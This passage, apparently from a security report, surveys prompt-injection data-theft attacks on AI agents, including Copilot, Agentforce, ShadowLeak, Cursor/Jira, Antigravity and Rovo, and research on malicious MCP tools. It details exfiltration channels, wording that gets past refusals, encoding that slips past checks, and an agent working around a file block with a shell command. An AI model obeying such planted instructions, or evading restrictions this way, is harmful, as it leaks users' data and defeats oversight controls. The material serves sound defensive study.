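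A year after the EchoLeak fix, Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that required one click on a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft domain. Copilot treated the search query in the link as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox, and put an email's subject line, which can contain a login code, into an image address. Microsoft's software converted image code into harmless text only after an answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The content security policy permitted Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from other sites, and Bing relayed the data to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Varonis recommends cleaning the output before the browser displays any of it, and treating every permitted domain that fetches outside addresses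 as a possible channel for leaks.

On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, collectively called ReLeak.

### ForcedLeak

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform, got past the content security policy because a domain on the policy's list of allowed domains was for sale. Companies use Agentforce to build agents that work with their customer records. Noma Labs reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces the discoverers' report.

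The attack started with a public web form for enquiries from potential customers. Its description field accepted 42,000 characters, ample room for planted instructions. The form's contents went into the customer database and had no effect until an employee asked the agent to look at the enquiry and answer its questions. The agent then looked up the email addresses of other potential customers and wrote them into an image address, and the employee did not have to click anything.

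The image address was on a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired but which the content security policy still permitted. Noma Labs bought the domain for $5 and received the data there, even though the browser enforced the policy correctly. A list of permitted domains is therefore safe only while someone keeps checking who owns them.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began allowing its agents to send output only to a list of trusted addresses. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates this restriction to 8 September 2025, about two weeks before the public disclosure. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described it as protecting data "after a successful prompt injection". The fix closes the outgoing channel, but planted text could still influence the agent.

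The list was also weak because it permitted every address under the domain Amazon uses for its cloud services, where many unrelated customers store files. In its guidance on Salesforce settings, PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products, advises against entries that cover sites with content from users or other untrusted sources. It also recommends blocking images from a trusted domain unless the application needs them, because a site that is safe to link to may not be safe to load images from.

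Noma Labs wrote both the planted text and the employee's request used in its test. It chose a request that sounded like ordinary office work and would make the agent act on the form. The test did not measure how many real employees would ask something similar, though such an agent is meant to answer enquiries.

### Superhuman and Google Forms

An attacker can also use a permitted domain that stores the data it receives where the attacker can read it, even if the domain doesn't forward data or change owners. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes such an attack on Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. The attacker sent the victim an email, which the victim did not have to open. When the victim asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant read the attacker's email along with all other mail from the past hour.

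Superhuman's content security policy allowed requests to the Google Docs domain, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's owner can create a link with the answers already filled in, and requesting that link can be enough to submit them. The planted text led the assistant to put the contents of the user's emails in such a link and present it as an image. The browser requested the image without the user clicking anything, which submitted the emails to the attacker's form, where the attacker read them. One response leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40.

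The browser handled this request like one for a harmless picture on the same domain. A designer who compiles a list of allowed domains must therefore check what each site does with requests, as well as whether its owner is trustworthy. Google did nothing wrong here, and an attacker could also use many other sites that let the public create forms or pages.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. Fixes to other parts of its products continued until 11 January 2026, the day before the disclosure. One of these products, Superhuman Go, could read web pages and search the user's email at the same time. In PromptArmor's test, a page of online reviews contained the planted text, and the assistant leaked financial figures from an email through an image one pixel wide. The image came directly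 from the attacker's domain, so the attacker did not need Google.

OpenAI's Codex agent later had the same gap. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes an email that caused the agent to submit the user's other emails to a Google Form through an image. PromptArmor reported this in April 2026, more than two years after ChatGPT began checking image addresses, and OpenAI has since fixed it. Embrace The Red had warned in its post on OpenAI's newer checks that a good protection may not reach every product, because developers elsewhere in a company may not know it exists.

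### Displays outside the chat window

A model's answer may appear in several places, and protecting one does not protect the others. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* tested an application that checks the identity of bank customers. Text planted in web material caused the model to write an image address containing a customer's personal details. The application recognised the answer as malicious and blocked it. But if a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to investigate, the browser would load the image and send the data. Blocking the answer made the leak more likely in one respect, because developers review flagged answers. PromptArmor reported the problem in November 2025. The company that handled reports for OpenAI closed the report as not applicable, but OpenAI reopened it in January 2026 and began work on a fix.

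Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch the links in messages to show a title and picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, pointed out that when a chatbot with access to private data posts a link, this fetch can leak the data without anyone clicking. The preview sends the same kind of request as a click would. A content security policy doesn't help when the messaging service's own servers make the request.

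The risk grew as people began using messaging apps to give instructions to agents. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, from early 2026, found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. The planted text could come from any untrusted source the agent read, and the link could carry any private data the model had. The remedy was a setting that turns off link previews, and Slack offers senders a similar option. The messaging service has to provide the setting and the agent's developer has to use it, so neither can easily solve the problem alone. PromptArmor would like services to offer the setting for individual chats, so that people can keep previews in other conversations.

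Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account, leaked data through messages to its own user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an attack that began with a skill, a file of instructions that teaches an agent how to do a task. People often download such files from the internet. In the test, five of the file's 81 lines contained planted instructions. The user uploaded the file and asked for a review of the week's work.

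Microsoft's documentation stated that Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or a Teams message, but in practice it did not ask when the recipient was the user. Such a message could contain images from outside servers, and when the user opened it in Teams, loading the images sent their addresses to the attacker. Judged by the recipient alone, the exception seems reasonable, because the user is already allowed to read everything in the message. The permitted-flow policy would allow the message for the same reason.

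The addresses contained download links for the user's files. Cowork can obtain links that let anyone who has them download a file without logging in, so one short link was enough to release a whole document. Limiting the length of addresses would therefore offer little protection. The user only had to open the message, without approving anything or clicking a link.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. This is more evidence than most case reports offer, but it is still compatible with a true success rate of about 55%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The trials also all used the same planted text, which its writers already knew worked. The text also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork used. That model searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

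PromptArmor described the attack as a risk in the product's design, and its report lists no fix from Microsoft. PromptArmor suggests that administrators limit which files each user can access, or block downloads from SharePoint. Blocking downloads stops Cowork from obtaining the links, but users can view the affected files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

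## Reported leaks through web requests and tool calls

An agent can also send private data out itself by putting it in the arguments of a tool call. The call may open a web page, query an outside service, look up a domain name, or hand a task to another agent. A content security policy governs only what the user's browser loads, so it does not cover calls that run on a server. In 2025 and 2026 researchers demonstrated leaks of this kind in products from OpenAI, Cursor, Google, Atlassian and Salesforce. There is much less evidence of criminals stealing data this way.

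### How private data gets into a request

Fetching a page sends its address to a server, just as loading an image does. The model writes the address as an argument of the tool call, and text planted by an attacker can make the model include an employee's name from an email it read earlier. The attacker's server can return an ordinary page so that nothing seems wrong. A query to any other outside service can carry data in the same way.

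A domain-name lookup can leak data even if no page loads. Before a computer contacts a server, it looks up the numerical address for the domain name. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers this lookup. If the model writes private data into the first part of a domain name, the owner receives the data with the lookup, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Domain names have a limited length, so a long document would take many lookups, but a company name and the size of a deal fit in one.

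Data can also leak through a subagent, which uses its own tools to carry out a task that the main agent describes in writing. If the description contains private data, the subagent can send that data out through any outgoing channel its tools provide. A check on the main agent's web requests would miss this leak because the subagent sends the data.

### ShadowLeak and requests from the provider's servers

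Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that reads websites and documents and then writes a report. Users can connect it to services such as Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how one email from an outsider could make Deep Research leak the contents of a user's mailbox.

In the demonstration, the mailbox contained a genuine message with an employee's name and home address. The attacker's email looked like a routine message about a reorganisation, and its instructions could be hidden from a human reader, for example in white text on a white background. The victim asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read both messages, added the employee's name and home address to a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it. The agent did not ask for confirmation, and nothing about the web request appeared on the screen.

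Radware also described its failed attempts. A plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address did not work, and neither did several disguised versions. The agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it. The researchers then directed the agent to a specific tool for opening addresses and told it to retry after failures. This produced some requests, but not all contained the personal data. The attack became reliable only when the planted text told the agent to encode the data first, claiming this would protect the data. It then succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

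Radware's researchers think the model encoded the data before a later check examined the request, so the check was applied only to a string that looked harmless. They inferred this without access to the system's internals, partly from the reasoning the agent displayed as it worked. If they are right, a label covering all of the model's output would still have applied after the encoding.

Radware calls the ShadowLeak transfer nearly impossible for the victim's employer to detect. The user's computer communicated only with ChatGPT, while OpenAI's servers read the emails and opened the attacker's address. A company's web filters and the monitoring software on its employees' computers don't record requests that start in OpenAI's cloud. When data leaks through an image, by contrast, the employee's own browser sends the request, and the company's logs may contain the full address. OpenAI could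 detect the ShadowLeak request more easily than the employer could because the request came from OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's check on image addresses did not help either, because it restricted what ChatGPT could display, and Radware observed no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open. An attacker could therefore use any server, without having to find a permitted domain that forwards or stores data.

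Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. A spokesperson told The Record that OpenAI welcomed such research and was continually improving its safeguards (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Radware recommends removing invisible text from emails before an agent reads them. It considers continuous monitoring more effective, with the system blocking actions that depart from the user's goal, which is close to what Radware's own agent-protection product is meant to do. Limiting the addresses an agent may open would be simpler, because it would not require judging the agent's purpose.

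Some agents work inside the user's browser, so their requests leave from the user's computer and they can use any account the user is logged in to. Willison describes how Brave, a browser company, tested two such products. In Perplexity's Comet browser, the researchers used a screenshot containing text too faint for a person to see. Comet read the user's email address from an account page and opened a web address containing it. With Fellou, the researchers only had to ask it to visit a page with planted text. Fellou then opened Gmail and sent out the title of a recent email. Willison could not tell from Brave's account whether either company had fixed the problem.

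### A support ticket in Jira

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Jira is a system companies use to track bugs and other work. Companies often connect Jira to Zendesk, a customer support service, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. In August 2025 Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, used this connection to steal an access token from a developer's code.

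In Willison's account, the attacker writes to the company's support address and the message becomes a Jira ticket. A developer who has connected Cursor to Jira through MCP then asks Cursor to look at the ticket, which contains an encoded passage that looks like part of an error report. Cursor decodes the passage, follows the instructions inside, finds the token in the code and opens a URL containing it. The planted text also includes a harmless explanation of the fault for Cursor to give the developer, and an instruction to leave out technical details.

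A stranger had written the ticket, but the developer had no obvious reason to distrust it because it was in the company's own system. Jira and Zendesk both worked as the company had configured them. An integrity label could have recorded that the text came from a stranger, but only if both systems had passed the label along with the text.

Models such as Claude often refuse an instruction to steal an access token. Zenity Labs avoided this by calling the token by the name of an everyday object and describing it by its first few characters. The agent could still find the token, but the request read like an odd detail of a debugging job. An open request to steal the token would have had the same target and destination, so a model's refusal depends partly on how the attacker describes the action.

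Willison reports that the attack worked at least some of the time, but gives no success rate with or without the false name, so it is unknown how much the name helped. Radware's attempts are better evidence that wording matters, because its direct requests failed and a later version succeeded, although Radware changed several things between them. The permitted-flow policy would treat the token the same way whatever the ticket called it.

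Cursor told Zenity Labs that this was "a known issue" and advised users to review every MCP server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. Willison doubts that this is practical, because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model. A developer following the advice might well have approved Jira. The security company Cato Networks had already described a similar attack through the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes Jira. In that attack, the agent followed instructions in an outsider's support ticket, using the privileges of the employee who ran it.

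### Antigravity and its browser subagent

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with agents based on its Gemini models, in November 2025. The main agent can start a subagent that operates a web browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that began when a user asked for help with software described in an online guide. The guide contained instructions in letters one pixel high. They led the main agent to collect samples of the user's code and the credentials for a cloud account, write them into a web address, and have the subagent open that address, supposedly to display a diagram of the code.

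Two default settings should have made this harder. One stopped Antigravity from opening files on the project's ignore list, which tells the version-control software what to leave out and often covers files containing credentials. This blocked the agent's first two attempts to read the credentials. The agent then printed the file with a shell command, which the restriction did not cover. Willison reproduces a condensed version of the planted text, which names the file but does not suggest this workaround. The agent's reasoning shows that the model came up with it after the other tools failed.

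The other setting allowed the browser to visit only certain domains, but Google's default list included a public testing service where anyone can create an address and inspect every request sent to it. The attacker could use such an address to collect credentials. The same weakness exposed Superhuman through Google Forms, though that leak involved an image, while here an agent opened the address.

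The main agent had already put the credentials in the address when it gave the subagent its task. The subagent then only had to open a page on an allowed domain, which browsers do routinely. To stop the leak at that point, the system would have needed a label on the task recording that it contained credentials and who could read them.

According to PromptArmor, Google's approach was to include a disclaimer about such risks. On its page for security researchers, Google listed data theft and running an attacker's code, both through planted instructions, as known issues in Antigravity. It was working on them and would not pay for further reports. Another researcher who had reported a leak through displayed images wrote that Google had classified it as intended behaviour. The difference matters to users because a company that calls something a known issue accepts that it needs fixing.

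Antigravity is based on Windsurf, another code editor, whose code Google had licensed. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025 and later found them in Antigravity. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described a further attack, which hid instructions in the title of a web page and combined the agent's ability to read secrets through the terminal with its display of images.

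Willison suggests giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits. This limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials, but it does not prevent the theft.

### Rovo and the web search setting

Atlassian's agent Rovo works across Jira, the company's document system Confluence, and other connected services. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a guide to organising tickets, apparently found online, and asked Rovo to organise some. Hidden text in the guide led Rovo to add the contents of tickets and documents to a URL on the attacker's website and open that URL. Nobody had to approve the request. A user who returned to the conversation later would see sensible suggestions about the tickets and no sign of the theft.

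Rovo's tool for opening web addresses accepted any address the model composed. This is the most direct way to leak data through web requests, because the attacker needs neither a permitted domain nor a subagent. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then restricted model-composed addresses in some of their products.

The attack also worked after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting removed the search tool but left the tool for opening search results, so it did not provide complete mediation. An administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer had access to the web.

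PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the researchers and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further in more than two months despite several reminders. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its account. Rovo also displayed images from outside servers, which gave an attacker a second channel for leaking data.

### SalesBleed and domain-name lookups

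Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak in 2025 by restricting its Agentforce agents to a list of trusted addresses. A year later, Zenity Labs bypassed this restriction using a set of flaws it called SalesBleed. The attack again started from the public enquiry form, and it could succeed whenever an employee asked the agent about the planted enquiry. The agent could read customer accounts as well as enquiries, so the researchers obtained company names, deal sizes and email addresses.

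*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the data left through domain-name lookups, which the check on trusted addresses did not catch. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the check misread some domain endings and special sequences of characters, so an address it should have removed could reach the employee's browser as an image, or reach Slack, which fetched it to make a preview. These accounts are compatible because a browser or messaging service normally looks up a domain name before fetching anything from that domain.

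Agentforce could also tell the employee it had blocked the content after the request had already gone out. Antipov compares this with a flaw that could let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, send working data to an attacker before the user approved the action. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), the user only had to open a prepared workspace and send the agent a message. A warning or an approval protects data only if the software waits for it before making any request, including a lookup.

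The remaining flaw let the agent reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee or showing who had started the action. An outsider could use this flaw to send employees fraudulent messages that appeared to come from the company's agent.

Zenity Labs reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. According to Poireault, the address check was repaired on 18 August. 三村 (2026) writes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the repair was confirmed on 19 August, and that the last fix, which makes the agent ask for approval before it posts in Slack, came on 21 September.

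### Evidence of use by criminals

Researchers staged the ShadowLeak, Jira, Antigravity, Rovo and SalesBleed attacks. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak, and 三村 found no confirmed exploitation of SalesBleed in public material. As with EchoLeak, these reports are only weak evidence that no theft took place. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the newest attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also came from a security company's researchers.

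Criminals plant text for other people's agents to read. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

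A Russia-aligned group has used planted text for a different purpose, to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing a passage about nuclear weapons. The passage probably works by provoking a refusal, whereas the researchers behind the Jira attack chose harmless words to avoid one.

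These reports show that real attackers use indirect prompt injection, but not that they have stolen private data with it. The websites were meant to obtain money, and the script was meant to hinder analysis. An attacker who can get an agent to make a payment could try to make it send a private file instead, though the agent would need access to one.

The public record probably understates data theft relative to other uses of planted instructions. Anyone can search the web for hidden text, but outsiders can't search the private mailboxes where emails with planted instructions sit. Victims are also more likely to notice a missing payment than a stolen document, because the original document stays in place.

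Attackers also have older ways to reach the same data. According to Antipov, in late 2025 attackers compromised software connections made by the company Gainsight, which put the data of many Salesforce customers at risk. An attacker who controls a trusted connection has little need to rely on a model's response to planted text.

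## Studies of third-party tools that collect data

Private data can also leak to a tool that the user has installed, because the tool's operator receives every argument the model passes to it. A list of permitted addresses doesn't prevent this if the tool's own server has to be on it. Defences that assume tools are honest, including several formal models, don't cover this case. The evidence comes mainly from malicious tools built by researchers and from surveys of published tools, not from reported thefts.

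### Requests in a tool's definition

Li, Liao and Cui (2025) point out in *Les Dissonances* that the model receives a tool's name, description and argument list but not its code. The model therefore chooses tools based on what their developers wrote about them, regardless of what the code does. Each argument can also have its own description, which the model uses to decide what to supply.

In one of their tests, a user asked for the airport nearest to Cali in Colombia, and the agent had a legitimate tool for finding airports. The researchers added a second tool, described as a way to check the location first. Its argument was named "location", but the argument's description required the value to include the user's current physical address. If the address was anywhere in the context, the model supplied it. The request also worked when the researchers put it in the tool's main description or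 conveyed it only through the name of an extra argument.

The location checker had no access to the conversation. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, keep the results of tool calls in a list of messages that tools are not allowed to read directly. But the model reads the whole list and writes the arguments for the next call. Blocking direct access between tools therefore does not stop the model from copying a document or a medical search returned by one tool into a call to another.

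Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, call such requests information overcollection. Their example is a restaurant-booking tool that requests the user's health details, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. They also describe a tool whose definition instructs the model to call it after every other tool and pass it the other tool's results for a "security check".

Researchers tested a server with misleading tool definitions 15 times in each of ten combinations of application and model, and the attack succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average. The application's system instructions sometimes greatly affected the success rate. GPT-4o resisted the attack in every trial in the code editor Cursor, but in a simple test application the attack always succeeded. Copying Cursor's system instructions into the test application reduced the success rate there from 100% to 6.7%.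 However, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 followed the misleading definitions in every trial in Cursor, so instructions that protect one model may not protect another.

### Reviewing descriptions and fixing versions

Users and the maintainers of tool repositories can read a tool's description before accepting it, but the descriptions of honest and malicious tools look much alike. Li, Liao and Cui found popular, honest tools whose descriptions state in capital letters that the model must always use them. LangChain's official repository already includes a tool that checks database commands for errors, so a malicious tool with the same stated purpose would not stand out.

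The description that a reviewer reads may also differ from the one that reaches the model. LangChain lets a developer create a set of tools at start-up, with names and descriptions fetched from a remote server. The researchers built a tool that supposedly tidied up addresses, with a harmless description that agents usually ignored. At start-up, its server replaced the description with an instruction to use the tool before any search on the review site Yelp, and agents then did so.

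Automated review has not done much better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran two popular scanners on them. Each scanner detected only four of the ten servers with misleading tool definitions. One of the scanners, mcp-scan, has to start a server to examine it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

An application that keeps running the reviewed version of a tool avoids malicious updates released later. Some installation instructions instead make the application fetch the latest release every time it starts. An author can then publish a harmless tool, wait until people have reviewed it, and release a malicious update, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues call a rug pull.

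But an unchanged copy of the code can still download a new description, as the address tool did. To catch that, the application would have to store the definitions the user approved and ask for approval again when they change. If the tool runs on its author's server, the user has no copy of the code to keep unchanged, and the author can also change what the tool does with the arguments without changing the definition.

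### How a tool attaches itself to another

A malicious tool can collect data only if the model calls it. Li, Liao and Cui found that a model can be led to call such a tool if the tool is presented as a helper for another one that the task needs. For instance, LangChain's YouTube search tool takes its input as a comma-separated list. When the researchers added a tool described as preparing such lists, the agent called it just before searching. The agent also called a malicious tool described as finding companies' stock-market symbols, which a legitimate financial news tool takes as input. GPT-4o could already supply the symbols and use the news tool without this help.

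Offers to explain error messages, check code before it runs, or validate data formats worked in the same way. A tool that claimed to detect malicious prompts was especially well placed to collect data, because agents called it at the start of a task and gave it the user's request. When an honest tool offered the same service, the agent's choice could depend on how the tools were described. In 30 searches, an agent using Qwen2.5 always chose a malicious search tool advertised as fast over a standard Google search tool.

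To find out how many real tools an attacker could target this way, the researchers collected 281 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex repositories between October 2024 and March 2025. They could run 66 of them without paying for accounts or setting up complicated systems. For each of the 66, their testing program used GPT-4o to write two malicious tools, one meant to run before the target and one after it. The program then gave an agent five different tasks for each position.

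The agent called a companion as intended for 50 of the 66 tools. For 48 of those 50, a companion also obtained data related to the target's work, including users' physical addresses and the contents of their documents. For 45 tools, a companion could corrupt the target's input or results, for example by replacing Netflix's stock symbol with Nike's.

The 66 tools were counted as vulnerable because an agent using one of them could also be induced to use a harmful companion tool, if someone had installed one. The 66 tools themselves were not malicious, and most had no defect that their developers could repair. The threshold was low. Each test ran five rounds with the companion before the target and five with it after, and one success in either position was enough. A companion that the agent called only one time in ten would still have had about a 65% chance of passing. Many companions succeeded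 far more often, and among the LangChain tools the median success rate for collecting data was 100% when the companion ran before the target and 30% when it ran after.

On ten of the targets, the researchers tried what seems the natural remedy, which is to remove any arguments the task doesn't require. A check compared each call's arguments with the user's request to decide what to remove. They also tried three other defences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the companion obtained the data.

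| Defence | Companion runs before target | Companion runs after target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| Removing unnecessary arguments | 54.9% | 43.8% |
| Removing unnecessary tools | 51.1% | 61.5% |
| Marking tool results as data | 59.0% | 40.2% |
| Detecting instructions in tool results | 50.0% | 61.5% |

None of the defences clearly helped, and the researchers attribute the differences to the randomness of the models. Marking or scanning tool results misses the attack because the request for data is in the tool's definition. Removing unnecessary tools eliminated many of the companion tools, but sometimes the honest tool as well. A companion tool could also get past this defence with a sentence in its description saying it was necessary. The check on arguments failed because the requested data looked relevant to the task, as an address does in a search for an airport.

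A stricter check could limit the form of an argument instead of judging its relevance. An argument that accepts only a three-letter airport code can carry about 14 bits, which is far too few for most street addresses. Repeated calls could carry more. The application would have to impose this limit, because the tool's argument list is written by its developer, who may be malicious.

### A weather server and a bank balance

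Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, demonstrated such a transfer between two MCP servers. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to a weather server, a beginner's example from Anthropic's documentation. The new code included a tool that sent data to a free website for inspecting web requests, and a prompt template (ready-made instructions that a server provides to the user). They installed the server in Claude Desktop next to a legitimate server connected to one author's account at the bank Monzo.

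The author selected the template to ask for a forecast. The template presented the bank balance as useful for weather advice, since someone short of money might prefer a bus to a taxi in the rain. Claude called the banking server, read the balance of £1,469.36, and passed it to the weather server's added tool along with the user's location and the time. The two servers never communicated directly. The demonstration took less than two hours to set up.

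Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent out the balance, and the author approved them all. The demonstration therefore shows that data can leak this way, but not that an ordinary user would allow it. Croce and South acknowledge that a careful person might wonder why a weather service needs to send anything to an outside website. The instructions also came from a template that the user had chosen, which is a more direct influence than a tool description in the background.

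The permitted-flow policy would block the call if the system treated the weather server's operator as a recipient, no matter how sensible the advice about taxis sounded.

### What public MCP servers can do

The weather example involved a malicious server, but a user's data can also leak when no server is malicious, if an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) measured how many published tools could be used in such a leak. The study collected 1,360 servers from two hosting sites and a public list, keeping only those packaged to run with a single standard command. Together they offered 12,230 tools.

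The researchers looked for three capabilities, which correspond closely to Willison's three conditions for theft. A language model classified the tools from their descriptions and argument lists, and three people checked its decisions. This left 5,666 tools that appeared to have at least one of the capabilities. The researchers then had an agent call these tools, with planted test data where possible, to see what they really did. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total:

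| Capability | Example | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in text that an outsider may have written | Fetching a web page | 487 |
| Reads private data | Opening a local file | 406 |
| Sends text to an outside destination | Sending an email | 190 |

Nineteen of the tools had more than one capability, so the rows add up to more than 1,062. The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, 27.2% of the sample, and only two servers had all three capabilities.

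A user can be at risk without either of those two servers. Someone who installs a web reader, a file reader and an email tool from three developers has assembled all three capabilities, even if each tool works exactly as described. A reviewer who examined the tools one at a time would have no reason to reject any. Nobody could review every combination in advance, because there are about 37.6 million ways to choose one confirmed tool for each role. Only the application that connects the tools can check which ones a particular user has.

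A tool can be among the survey's 1,062 without being faulty or having been used in an attack. A file reader, for example, has to read files. Data leaks only if one user has all three capabilities installed, the agent encounters planted text, the model follows it, and the application runs the resulting calls.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues tested some of these further steps with ten combinations of mostly popular tools, running each combination ten times in Cursor with automatic execution switched on. Nine of the ten combinations leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The combination of a web reader, a file reader and Gmail leaked in eight of its ten runs. The combination of a web scraper, a work planner and a catalogue of music recordings never leaked. The researchers think the model had trouble finding a connection between such unrelated tools.

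The choice of model made an even larger difference. A further test of the Gmail combination covered five applications and three styles of planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs. The servers had the same capabilities for every model.

The count may also be too low because the researchers could only confirm tools that they could run. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services where the researchers could not easily register, and others needed databases or other software that was hard to set up.

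### Data that the tool's own code takes

A tool that runs on the user's computer can collect data that the model never passes to it. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain that such a tool normally sees the user's request and other tools' results only if the model passes them as arguments. But the tool's code inherits the agent's access to the computer's files, which often include saved memories, private documents and passwords. The code can send these to the tool's developer while still doing its expected job, such as returning an accurate weather forecast.

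In this case, the model did not disclose the data. It only called a weather tool, and code that it never saw stole the data. The attacker has to manipulate the model only when the data is transferred through the tool call's arguments. Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out that malicious code in a locally installed server can run as soon as the server starts, before the model has used any of its tools. Training the model to distrust tool descriptions would not stop such code.

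The two routes need different controls. A check on arguments can stop the model from giving a bank balance to a weather tool, but it can't detect that tool opening a password file. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running code, can block the tool's access to the password file but would still let the bank balance through, because the tool is supposed to receive arguments and contact its server. A tool that runs entirely on its author's server cannot read the user's files directly, so the check on arguments matters most there.

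Another option for local tools is to scan their code before installation. Hu and colleagues used coding models to write 1,300 malicious tools with 13 kinds of behaviour, from theft to encrypting files, and inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools. With GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, a working malicious tool cost about two to three cents. The researchers tested six scanners on these tools and on 1,147 code repositories that they assumed were harmless.

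VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, missed almost every malicious tool. Cisco's MCP scanner was much better at detecting direct theft. Among the altered real tools, it missed 13.6% of those that sent out their arguments and 20% of those that sent out local files, and it wrongly flagged only about seven benign repositories. But it missed 90% of the tools that searched for stored passwords and keys. Flagging every tool that any of the six scanners flagged reduced this miss rate to 4.3%, but it also meant wrongly flagging about two-thirds of the benign repositories.

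Hu and colleagues conclude that existing scanners are unreliable, which is true of the full range of behaviours, but Cisco's results suggest that a scan is worth running to find code that sends files away. The researchers varied the structure of the malicious code but did not tailor it to evade any one scanner, so a determined attacker might evade detection more often. They also cite another study that found malicious tools to be rare in practice, so a scanner that flags two-thirds of honest repositories would produce too many false alarms for users to pick out the few real cases.

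A sandbox does not depend on recognising malicious code, but someone has to set its limits. Hu and colleagues warn that loose limits leave the agent exposed, while tight ones stop legitimate tools from working. The limits also cannot be left to the tool's author. Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe installation instructions that run a server inside a container, but with settings that give the server access to every file on the machine. Containers normally separate a program from the rest of the computer, so a user who copied these instructions would appear to have a sandbox but would lack its protection.

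### Isolating tools from one another

A model that works with one tool cannot pass on another tool's results if it never reads them. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built on this principle. Each third-party app runs in its own environment with its own copy of the model and its own context. A trusted central component, the hub, receives the user's request and sends each part to the right app. An app that needs something from another must send a fixed-format request through the hub, and the user has to permit the exchange.

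In the weather example, the model working with the weather server would not have the bank balance in its context. It would have to request the balance through the hub, and the user would see that a weather app was trying to contact a banking app. Wu and colleagues report that the system stopped the attacks they tried, including attempts to steal data from other apps. On a standard set of tasks, it did everything that an otherwise similar system without isolation could do. The extra steps increased running time by less than 30% for about three-quarters of requests.

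The protection still depends partly on the user's judgement. A weather app's request for a bank balance looks odd, but Li, Liao and Cui expect ordinary users to have difficulty refusing malicious tools that do what they claim and request only data that suits the task, such as a location checker that requests a location. Tasks with many steps also produce frequent questions, which tire people.

IsolateGPT keeps apps apart, but its hub still reads the descriptions of untrusted apps when it plans the work and decides which apps to use. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) showed in *ACE* that a malicious description could influence the plan, and that a malicious app's output could disrupt or take over the steps that followed.

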